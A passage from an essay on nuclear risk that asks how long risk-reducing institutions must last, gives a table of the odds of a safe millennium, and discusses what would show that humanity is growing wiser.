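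Some institutions have lasted much longer than most states. The papacy and Japan's imperial house are well over a thousand years old, and the Al-Azhar mosque in Cairo has been a center of learning since the tenth century. Sandberg mentions China's imperial examinations, which selected officials for about 1,300 years under successive dynasties. He thinks civilizations persist because they adapt their institutions while staying coherent.

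We remember these examples because they survived, so they tell us little about the odds for a new institution. Most of them also had an easier task. A church can lose wars, change its doctrines and split, and still count as the same church. An agency that keeps nuclear risk low has to go on doing that particular job, even when powerful governments want it to stop. The examinations are the closest parallel because they kept the same basic purpose, but they served the rulers who paid for them.

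If an improvement cut the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe from 0.25% to 0.01% and then disappeared for good, its value would depend heavily on how long it lasted.

| How long the improvement lasts | Chance of 1,000 years without a nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% |
| 300 years | 17% |
| 500 years | 27% |
| 750 years | 50% |
| 1,000 years | 90% |

An institution that lasted as long as an ordinary state would do little good unless people replaced it each time it failed. Three periods of 300 safe years, separated by two fifty-year lapses, would give about a 71% chance of a safe millennium. Five-year lapses would raise the chance to about 88%. So no institution has to last a thousand years, as long as people notice quickly when one has failed and can replace it. By this standard, the months without talks since New START expired matter less than whether a new agreement takes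 five years or fifty.

### What would count as growing wisdom

More years without a nuclear war would be poor evidence of growing wisdom, because luck or fear could produce them too. Better evidence would be governments acting before a disaster frightened them. Washington and Moscow agreed to the hotline and the test ban only after the Cuban missile crisis. Another test is whether governments create the crisis communications network that experts favored in the 2024 survey. The median expert gave it only a 15% chance of being set up within three years. If that is the chance without a gain in wisdom, and a wiser world would have a 60% chance, then setting up the network in that time would multiply the odds that the world has grown wiser by four, and failing to would cut them by about half.

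Effort is easier to measure than wisdom. An interview about Ord's book in the Los Angeles Review of Books describes a more mature humanity as one that puts as much time and talent into governing new technologies as people now put into developing them. Lacey's *Philosopher Toby Ord on Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* reports Ord's suggestion that the world start by spending 1% of its income on existential risk, when it was spending less on this than on ice cream. A large increase would show that people took the danger seriously, but not that they were spending the money well, so we would also want to see militaries investigate their near misses openly and change their procedures afterward.

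It is hardest to learn whether restraint can outlast the people who first felt the need for it. Almost everyone who remembers Hiroshima is now over 80, and within about twenty years the norm against using nuclear weapons will depend on people who know of their use only from others. If leaders in the 2050s are as reluctant to use nuclear weapons in a serious crisis as Kennedy was in 1962, that will be some evidence that one generation can pass its caution on to the next, which would have to happen about forty times in a thousand years.
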